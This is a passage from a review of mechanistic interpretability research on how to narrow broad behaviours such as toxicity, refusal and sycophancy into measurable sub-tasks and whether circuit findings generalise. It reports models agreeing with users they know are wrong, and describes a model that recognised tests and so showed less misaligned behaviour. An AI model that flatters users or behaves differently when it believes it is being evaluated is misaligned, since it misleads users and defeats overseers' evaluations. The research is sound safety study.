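All three models have a gap of 4 on the first pair, so that pair alone can't distinguish them. When Tom comes first, the gap is 3.5 for the model that tracks who did what, 3.8 for the one that uses the last verb, and 0 for the one that reacts to words. The last-verb model fails only when "you" comes first, where its gap is −3.6.

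A real model will probably mix these rules. If it does, the researcher should use the four longer sentences to search for the circuit, because the two sentences in each pair contain exactly the same words. Patching between "ruined" and "fixed" in the short sentences would also pick up the word association.

Shah and colleagues split harm into 55 kinds, but this did not prevent their probes from relying on shortcuts. They built each probe from only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out examples, but 0.65 when they combined the probes and tested them on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, where always giving the same answer would score 0.5. Many of the words that set off the probes were related to the harm in question, but others were harmless, such as "say", "top" and "stopped".

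Other researchers built the test into their prompts. Zhao and colleagues included harmless requests that contain violent words, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Vennemeyer and colleagues included "terribly effective" in their examples of praise, since it is strong praise despite the word "terribly". They added "perfectly adequate" as a control because it sounds like praise but isn't.

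### Checking the sub-task against the broad behaviour

A circuit that handles only "idiot" is of little use to someone interested in insults. The easiest check is to try other pairs, such as "embarrassment" and "inspiration", if the tokeniser keeps them whole. *Head Pursuit* (2025) did something similar for toxic words. It used one set of words to choose attention heads in Mistral, reversed the output of those heads, and then counted toxic words outside that set. It also scored the text with a separate classifier, which marked noticeably fewer replies as toxic. Reversing random heads tended to leave that number unchanged or raise it.

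The next check is whether the sub-task and the broad behaviour move together. The researcher weakens the proposed components, lets the model write freely, and has people label a sample of the results. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Intact model | Proposed components weakened | Random components weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| " idiot" minus " artist" after hostile sentences | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
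| Replies with an insult | 20% | 11% | 19% |
| Replies with a threat | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals and incoherent replies | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The components affect insults in general, though less than they affect the choice of "idiot", and they have no visible effect on threats. The researcher can therefore claim to have found part of how the model produces insults, but not how it produces toxic text in general. The last row matters because an automatic scorer may rate refusals oddly, as Beniwal and Singh suspected of PolyGuard.

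Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether their results from arithmetic and simple factual prompts held on two outside benchmarks. One contains questions on which people are often misinformed, such as what lies under Denver airport. On this benchmark, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The second, SYCON-Bench, contains conversations in which the user either never states the false belief outright or keeps pressing it. The researchers computed new directions from this benchmark's labelled replies. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions differed much less in their effect on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10).

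They also recorded that their study doesn't cover emotional validation, mimicry or accepting the way a user frames a question, and that they had no realistic benchmark for praise. For the insult task, researchers would record that it covers one-word insults aimed at "you" in short English prompts, and leaves out threats, slurs, sarcasm, teasing between friends and anything that takes several sentences to say.

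### A forbidden word: avoidance made exact

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from that of the IOI study, made an early attempt to narrow avoidance. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word, but not to use a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", forbidding "California" puts the two instructions in conflict, while forbidding "Florida" does not. The task is unusually well defined for one about avoidance, because the two prompts differ in one word and the score is the probability of one known answer.

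Their dataset has 2,634 prompts. They analysed only those where the model answered correctly more than half the time when a wrong word was forbidden, and where forbidding the right answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. Across the dataset, this cut averaged more than a thousandfold. A thousandfold cut in odds would lower a probability of 90% to about 0.9%.

They divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP blocks and the initial embedding. They then took what each component writes directly to the final position when the right answer is forbidden, and patched it into a run where a wrong word is forbidden. Patching 35 components, or 3.3%, suppressed the right answer as strongly as patching all of them. The behaviour is therefore localised by share of components, but the count covers only the last step because the method ignores how components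 affect one another.

The 35 components had little in common. The ten most important heads gave an average of 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the heads outside that group, which suggests that they find the word and suppress it. But individual heads varied widely. The top head gave the word 57.1% of its attention, while the twelfth-ranked component, also a head, gave it only 0.04%. One head outside the 35 attended to the word more than the twelfth-ranked head did and also suppressed it more strongly. The researchers could not fully explain why even one of these heads attends where it does, and called the mechanism "messy heuristics".

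The researchers did find that some heads attend to words that are not forbidden. One tends to attend to "California". With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers described the assistant as being "from California", that rate dropped to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. Restoring the top suppressing head to its earlier output raised the rate to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and restoring four MLP blocks as well raised it to 94.3%.

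Wang, Wang and colleagues took this as a warning for the whole field. They argued that if a model carries out a trivial rule in such a complicated way, understanding advanced systems or guaranteeing how they behave may be extremely difficult. They also gave two reasons why this might not follow. First, Llama-2 may not be very capable, in which case better models could have cleaner mechanisms. They found no such trick for the 70-billion-parameter version, though they had not examined its heads in the same detail. Second, heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong units, so that a tidy mechanism looks untidy when divided that way.

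The California prompt can also support the opposite conclusion. The researchers found it by studying which words the heads attend to, so partial knowledge of the mechanism led them to a failure that ordinary testing would probably have missed. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. The task was tractable for someone who wants predictions of that kind, but not for someone who wants a short description that gives the model's answer on every prompt, because that description would have to cover every quirk like this one.

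The task also fails one of Redwood's criteria, because text in which someone forbids the word "California" must be very rare. The heads may therefore do some more general job that only happens to produce this behaviour. The analysis is unfinished, covers one odd task and studies only whole heads, so it is weak evidence that avoidance can't be understood. It is better evidence that a clear score and a small set of components don't guarantee a simple explanation.

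### Refusal and sycophancy traced through directions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction. However, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. These directions have nearly the same effect on whether a model refuses but differ in how they make it refuse. A direction like this gives circuit analysis a target when the behaviour is a whole reply.

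Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used directions for refusal and sycophancy to split the computation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into two parts. They looked for the edges before a chosen layer that build up the signal along each direction, and for the later edges that carry a change in that signal to the model's output. They counted a circuit as faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the effect.

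| Part of the computation | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Building the signal | 699 edges (0.27% of those available) | 16,451 edges (6.3%) for a signal in the prompt; for a signal in the reply, 14,656 edges (3.1%) were not enough |
| Carrying a change in the signal to the words | 8,000 edges (4.1%) | 2,998 edges (4.3%) |

The later half is fairly compact for both behaviours. For sycophancy, steering lowered the average score on 64 questions from 80.2 to 38.7. When the effect could pass only through the 2,998 edges, the score fell almost as far, to 39.4. With a random set of edges, it was 79.7. A researcher who looked only at this half might conclude that sycophancy has a small circuit.

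They then tested how much of ordinary sycophancy the direction accounts for. They gave the model the same questions with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be, and measured its preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one. The preference was 0.25 with the sycophantic instruction and −0.15 with the other. Replacing only the signal along the direction with its value from the non-sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the gap between these two preferences, leaving a preference of about 0.13. Replacing everything except that signal removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state at that layer removed 80.8%.

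Circuits that run directly from the instructions to the output were also large. One with 9,776 edges recovered only 17% of the effect, although removing it eliminated sycophancy almost as well as the non-sycophantic instruction did. A circuit with 99,979 edges recovered 77%. In this model, then, sycophancy passes through a direction that can be used to control it effectively but is only part of how the model normally produces it.

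The contrast with refusal comes from a single model, and the two sets of edges show somewhat different things. The 699 refusal edges restore a signal that the researchers had artificially disturbed, which doesn't show how the model forms that signal from a harmful request. For sycophancy, they tested the behaviour of the smaller signal-building circuits on only eight questions, and one language model did all the scoring. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn against comparing edge counts when the graphs or targets differ. Their sycophancy score may well mix the behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues separated, which would be another reason for a broad circuit.

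### Factual agreement as a handle on dishonesty

Dishonesty is even harder to define than sycophancy, because it depends on what the speaker believes. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, narrowed it to agreeing with a false answer to a trivia question. The model sees a prompt such as "I believe the answer to this question is Sydney. Am I correct?" and a matched version with the right answer. In a second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false without being given a user's opinion, and in a third it is instructed to lie.

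Pandey studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each task, he ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed between the right and wrong versions, then used the square root of the total number of heads to set how many top heads to keep. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so he kept 15, and 13 of them were the same for agreeing with users and for judging whether statements were true. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. When he replaced the true-or-false task with one that had no right or wrong answers, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15, so the original overlap isn't just due to the same heads being active in every task.

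Silencing the 13 shared heads raised Gemma's rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads help keep the model from agreeing with a user who is wrong, and that models detect the error and agree anyway. The stable accuracy supports the first claim, because a model that had lost its knowledge would also agree more often. But it also means that Gemma can judge statements without the heads that ranked highest for that task.

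The effect isn't consistent across models either. In Qwen3-8B, which already agreed with every wrong user, silencing the shared heads lowered the rate of agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing would give on a balanced set of true and false statements, so it can't show that any knowledge survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes the Llama result to redundancy. Other interventions on the same model, including patching, did have an effect.

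His attempt to widen the task again is the most useful part for someone choosing a sub-task. When the user gives an opinion with no right answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads rank highly. But they write in a nearly unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.14), and silencing them had small effects that differed in sign between models. Studying factual agreement is therefore no substitute for studying agreement with opinions. The overlap with instructed lying was also lower in most of the seven models he tested, between 25% and 74%. None of the tasks covers a model that misleads someone for a purpose of its own.

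### When narrowing loses what mattered

A sub-task can pass every test and still leave out what made the concept worth studying. This is likely when the harm depends on context, as with "I hope you get everything you deserve". It can also happen when a model has several ways to do the same harm. For example, if someone weakens the circuit for one-word insults and the model produces sarcasm instead, the score on the insult task improves but the output is just as harmful to the reader.

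A subtler problem is that researchers tend to pick the part of a concept that can be scored most cleanly, which may be the part that matters least. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. It warns that studying only selected sub-tasks may lead the field to develop methods that don't work in the settings that matter for safety. It also suggests learning the division into tasks from the model instead of having people define it. That might avoid splits that make sense only to people, but the researcher would still have to decide which of the resulting tasks relate to toxicity.

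A sub-task may be too narrow if an intervention changes its score a lot but leaves the broad measure unchanged, or if the sub-task excludes the examples that first made someone worry. In either case, studying a second sub-task from a different part of the concept will usually teach more than analysing the first in more detail.

### When another method is better

Many questions about a broad behaviour can be answered without finding a circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail.

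| Question | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model write insults, and to whom? | Behavioural tests | People agree with the labels, and the prompts resemble real use |
| Is this request or reply harmful? | A probe | It works on new kinds of text and ignores harmless uses of violent words |
| Can the model be made less sycophantic? | Steering or further training | The text stays fluent, and other behaviours don't change |
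| Which parts produce this choice, and how? | Circuit analysis | The parts reproduce the choice and explain new cases |

A probe can be good enough without an account of the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness direction inside a model, and it matched or beat the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. But a detector can do much worse on unfamiliar text, as Shah and colleagues' probes did when they dropped from 0.90 to 0.65. Pandey trained probes on sycophancy and tested them on false statements. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. He judges that a usable monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms.

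Steering can also work on a behaviour whose circuit is broad. On 300 questions, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies by steering on the prompt, 21.0% by steering during the reply, and 74.9% by doing both. Someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy could steer and test for side effects without analysing the 99,979-edge circuit, which would add little.

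Removing selected parts of a model is less likely to work when the signal is spread across many of them. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) looked for attention heads that promote toxic words. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the top five heads carried only about 10% of the signal, and removing the selected heads worked no better than removing random ones.

Circuit analysis is worth the extra work when someone needs to know why a model fails or where it will fail next. A behavioural test of the forbidden-word task would have shown that Llama-2 usually avoids the forbidden word, but it would have revealed the problem with "California" only if someone had thought to put that word in the prompt.

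## Whether findings carry over to other prompts, tasks and larger models

The study of forbidden words used what it had found about the mechanism to predict a failure on a prompt outside its dataset. Most circuit studies offer less evidence that their findings carry over, because they find and test a circuit on one set of prompts in one model. Researchers need separate tests to show that the circuit also explains other wordings of the task, that its parts do similar work in other tasks, and that a larger model solves the task the same way. For example, a circuit could explain every wording of a task in GPT-2 small and still have no counterpart in a model a hundred times the size.

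### Other wordings of the same task

According to Wang and colleagues' account of indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs only once. They therefore predicted that the model would make more errors if a distractor sentence, such as "Mary was happy", repeated the recipient's name. Such sentences raised its error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%.

One of the researchers came up with these prompts after about an hour's thought. The team acknowledges that trial and error would also have found them, because the task is so simple. The prediction was only partly right. When both names are repeated, the three-step rule leaves no name to output, but the model ranked the right name above the other on more than three quarters of the prompts.

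Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what the circuit itself does on such prompts. They wrote two variants of the task. DoubleIO mentions the recipient twice before the blank, and TripleIO mentions her three times, so a rule that drops the most repeated name would choose the wrong person. They ran the full model and the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference:

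| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does well on prompts where its supposed rule should fail, and much better than the model it is meant to explain. This result comes from the way researchers test circuits, so it doesn't count in the circuit's favour.

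Nainani and colleagues test the circuit by replacing the signals outside it with averages. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes paths to the heads that detect repetition from the second "John" but not from any other word. When "Mary" also occurs twice, the averages block the signal about her. The S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to a repeated name, then reduce it only for "John", and the circuit gets the answer right almost every time. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, the S-inhibition heads receive both signals, and one of these heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

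A researcher who checked only whether the circuit gave right answers would have concluded that it generalised. Comparing it with the full model showed that it was not faithful, because a ratio of 2.59 is as much a failure as a ratio well below 1.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do explain the new prompts. For DoubleIO, they added the missing paths from the second "Mary". This added 10 edges to the original 110, and the circuit reached 77% of the model's logit difference. TripleIO took 20 extra edges and reached 79%. They also repeated the search for important heads with path patching and found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. They could not fully explain what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. The model does better when the recipient's name comes first, and one head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first.

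The heads and their roles therefore carried over to the new prompts, but the three-step rule and the exact set of connections did not. Anyone who refers to "the IOI circuit" should say whether they mean the heads and their roles, the rule, or the connections.

IOI may be a favourable case. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Because people can word a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, or predict how steering that circuit will affect the model's response to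 an unfamiliar wording. They found no strong evidence that training models with sparse weights solves the problem.

Their measurements compare which edges appear in each circuit, not what the circuits do. Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Low overlap is therefore a good reason to test whether a circuit transfers, but it doesn't settle whether it does. When Rai and colleagues ran such tests, performance sometimes fell gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for questions about the first object in a list of objects and boxes. It scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

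Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit's edges about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well lowered the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, the two styles shared 73% of what the paper calls lexical task heads.

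Franco and colleagues traced IOI in four languages and found that the model reused components across languages. The signals between those components were often specific to one language, though traces for related languages were more alike. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how much of the mechanism is the same.

### Predicting failures from changes in the circuit

If a model uses different parts for two versions of a task, it may also be worse at one of them. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun turns this idea into a measurement. He divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge $e$ in the model a score on each subtask $s$:

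$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[L(M_{-e}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{-e}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated, and $L$ measures performance. The score is the average change in $L$ when the edge is ablated. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit because it keeps a number for every edge rather than classifying each edge as inside or outside the circuit.

He compares two soft circuits by their rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if both put the edges in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is stable at level $\varepsilon$ if

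$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim\mathcal{S}}\left[\rho(c_s,c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is a collection of ways to divide the task. In words, two subtasks drawn at random must have similar soft circuits on average, even under the least favourable division in the collection.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. When he linked every pair of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.4, all 64 were connected, so some parts of the model seem to matter for addition in general. At a threshold of 0.6, they split into roughly five groups. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with the longer number second.

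Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a model that used this fact could treat both orders alike. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. The match between circuits and accuracy is only a correlation, which Sun says may point to a causal link. Swapping the numbers and checking the answers would also have revealed the accuracy gap. The measurement would be more useful if it predicted failures on prompts that nobody had scored.

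De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words in three languages. For each model, they found the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for problems in digits and measured how much these units overlapped with the top 1% for each worded format.

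| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

They then added up the importance scores of the digit circuit's units on each problem. Problems with low totals almost always got wrong answers. Higher totals made a right answer more likely but far from certain, since a model can use the circuit and still fail for some other reason.

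The method does not need the right answers to the worded problems, but a simpler method does at least as well. It uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as the circuit did in English (11.9% and 11.0%), and clearly more in Spanish (20.4% and 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% and 6.0%). The circuit still added information that entropy lacked. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy, or of when it should stop doing so.

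The same procedure might help with a broad behaviour. A researcher could find a circuit using one-word insults, which are easy to score, and then measure how strongly it responds to threats or sarcasm. A weak response would suggest that the findings don't extend to those cases, though a strong response wouldn't settle whether they do.

### Other tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided early evidence that some tasks share parts of their circuits, so researchers may not have to start again with each task. The paper compares IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to copy one of several candidates from the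 prompt.

GPT-2 small was poor at Colored Objects, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium. It always answered with one of the three colours and was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. The researchers then used path patching to find the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two sets shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

Both circuits detect a repetition and end with mostly the same heads copying a word to the output, but their middle steps differ. In IOI, inhibition heads make the copying heads attend less to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads carry information about the question to the final position and direct the copying heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random heads left accuracy at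 49.9%.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours, so it didn't help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the model behave as it does in IOI. Accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, because it used knowledge of one task to repair the model's performance on another.

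The overlap alone could have another explanation. Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks share many heads and MLP blocks, so some heads may appear in both circuits only because nearly every prompt needs them. However, Merullo and colleagues note that the published greater-than circuit has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They chose Colored Objects because they expected it to need a similar process to IOI, so their result supports reuse among tasks that involve choosing and copying a word from the prompt. It provides little evidence about whether the heads behind an insult also help to produce a threat. A researcher would need a similar repair or removal experiment to test that.

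### Larger models

The usual advice is to start with the smallest model that shows the behaviour, because it has fewer components to test. Applying the findings to a larger model relies on the universality hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The hypothesis can't hold in every detail, as He et al. found that even models of the same design differ in how many heads they need for IOI. A head's number in one model also doesn't identify the matching head in another, so a researcher can at most hope to find heads with the same roles.

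When Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI study in GPT-2 medium, they found all the types of head from the smaller model, but one of them worked differently. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names and lower their scores, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the single negative head attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model get the right answer. It was the most important head for the logit difference. Someone who assumed that it worked as in GPT-2 small would have expected it to reduce performance.

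Mistakes can also change with model size. The larger versions of GPT-2 rarely make the mistakes that the smallest one makes with certain names, so an explanation of those mistakes would rarely apply to them.

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger circuit for the same task. With the tracing method of Franco and colleagues, the average IOI trace had 87 nodes in Gemma-2-2B and 85 in GPT-2 small, which has far fewer parameters. For choosing a gendered pronoun, Gemma's traces had 8 nodes, compared with 27 in GPT-2 small. But the signals in Gemma's traces were harder to describe. A language model could write a reliable description for 31% of them, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 63% in GPT-2 small. These models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

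#### Attribution graphs on a production model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went straight to a model in commercial use, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, attribution graphs, explains one prompt at a time:

1. They train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
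2. They run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
3. They remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. They test the resulting story by changing the same features in the original model.

One prompt requires the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of how the model gets the answer.

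Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph doesn't show why a head attends where it does. A graph for one prompt may not apply to similar prompts. The researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems they examined.

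Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for harmful requests in general, which combine input from features for many specific kinds of harmful content. They think the specific features came from the original training on text, and that later training as an assistant joined them into a broader concept. If so, studying narrow kinds of harm can help explain a broad one, at least when the model has to recognise a request. The finding doesn't cover how a model writes toxic text.

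Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study in 2026 using the ordinary neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they didn't need a replacement model with trained features. Tracing the Dallas question gave 257 high-scoring neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups matching those in the Haiku study. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

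They also tested 50 questions of this kind. Turning a single neuron up or down made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of them, so the finding has some support beyond one prompt. The match between the six groups is less convincing than the steering results, because the researchers knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. They also say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

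The two-step mechanism therefore appeared in two models from different families, with two methods. Finding a circuit in a larger model is now much easier than explaining it. The arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues included models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it measured only which units the models used, not what those units compute.

### Choosing tasks under the streetlight

Wang and colleagues raised the streetlight objection to their own study. They picked IOI largely because they expected to succeed with it, and they think it probably doesn't represent how hard interpretability is in general or the behaviours people most want to understand. Some other researchers think sentences of exactly this form are uncommon in web text, so training may have done little to make the model good at them.

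The selection affects more than IOI. If researchers study only tasks that look easy and publish mainly the successes, the published circuits will make models seem more orderly than they are, and adding more circuits chosen in the same way would not correct this.

Easy tasks may reveal building blocks that the model uses elsewhere. The Colored Objects experiment supports this, as do the attention heads that the model reuses across different wordings of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In a larger model, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to show that features for adding numbers were also active in very different contexts that call for addition. But the known building blocks mostly copy, compare or add. They may well help a model write a threat, since almost all text involves copying, without explaining what makes the text a threat.

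Another defence is that easy tasks are good places to test methods. Wang and colleagues discovered on IOI that an average can retain the information it is supposed to remove, and this lesson applies to any task. The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that work on models unlike future ones is valuable mainly for what it teaches about methods. But a method that works on easy tasks can fail on harder ones. According to the same post, most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models acting over many steps and writing long chains of reasoning.

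Well-studied tasks also give researchers published circuits to use as benchmarks. Franco and colleagues, for instance, checked their tracing method against these circuits. But published circuits can be incomplete or include unnecessary parts. Zhang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit lacks some parts that matter, and Shi and colleagues found that it contains edges it doesn't need. A new method that disagrees with the published circuit may be wrong, or it may have found something the original study missed. Models compiled from a known program avoid this uncertainty, but they are even less like the models people use.

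#### Training a toy model instead

Some researchers would go further and train a small model on only the narrow task, then interpret that model. Their reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. A general language model probably has many circuits that overlap with the one under study. Most of these stay inactive on a narrow set of prompts, so a component can seem to have one simple function when it has several. The explanation may then fail on more varied prompts.

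A toy model has fewer hidden functions, and a researcher can test it on everything it was built to do, so an explanation of it is more likely to be true. The explanation's limits are also obvious, whereas readers can more easily assume that a circuit found in GPT-2 small applies to language models in general.

Because a toy model has nothing else to do, it might solve the task in a way that no general model does. Studying it also can't explain some behaviour of real models, such as why a particular chatbot behaves strangely on a particular kind of prompt. This matters a great deal for toxicity, because a model trained only to choose between "idiot" and "artist" would have learned nothing about hostility from ordinary text. A toy model is a better choice for testing whether a method can recover a known mechanism than for learning how a chatbot produces insults.

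#### Is the whole approach mistaken?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly that AI models are complex systems, like weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They note that meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule, and see no reason to expect that tracing neurons will explain a language model. They also argue that if a paragraph could capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, the model could probably have been far smaller.

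They add that a short explanation leaves out edge cases, where much of the danger lies. They also point to a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about terabytes applies mainly to attempts to explain a whole model. Someone who studies a single behaviour can accept it and still hope for a short explanation, because most of the model's knowledge is irrelevant to that behaviour. The point about edge cases is harder to answer. The original IOI circuit, for example, fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. But partial explanations have led researchers to some edge cases, such as the repeated names in IOI and the assistant "from California".

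Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change a behaviour. This approach, called representation engineering, suits broad behaviours better than circuit analysis does. Steering results for refusal and sycophancy support this, although steering doesn't explain how the model normally produces the behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott have worked on representation engineering, so they aren't neutral in this comparison.

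They describe the returns from interpretability so far as roughly nonexistent. Three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. The Dallas experiments count if the aim is to learn how a model reasons on some prompts, but not if it is to guarantee that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit.

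### Sub-tasks tied to a practical goal

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes a different way to choose what to study. A team first names a goal that matters in its own right, which the post calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. However easy the task is to measure, it is a good proxy only if success on it would convince the team that it had come closer to the goal.

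The post's main example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoder features. They did not need a circuit, and they had only a limited understanding of what else was happening inside the model.

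A circuit study can fit this approach if it makes a testable prediction. The post suggests finding a small change to a prompt that should change the model's behaviour in a particular way, or writing prompts that should make the model fail. By this standard, the distractor test is one of the most valuable parts of the IOI study. The post expresses scepticism about work on toy models and GPT-2 small, because findings about them may be quirks that don't generalise. It doesn't rule out such work, but calls for a more convincing link to a goal.

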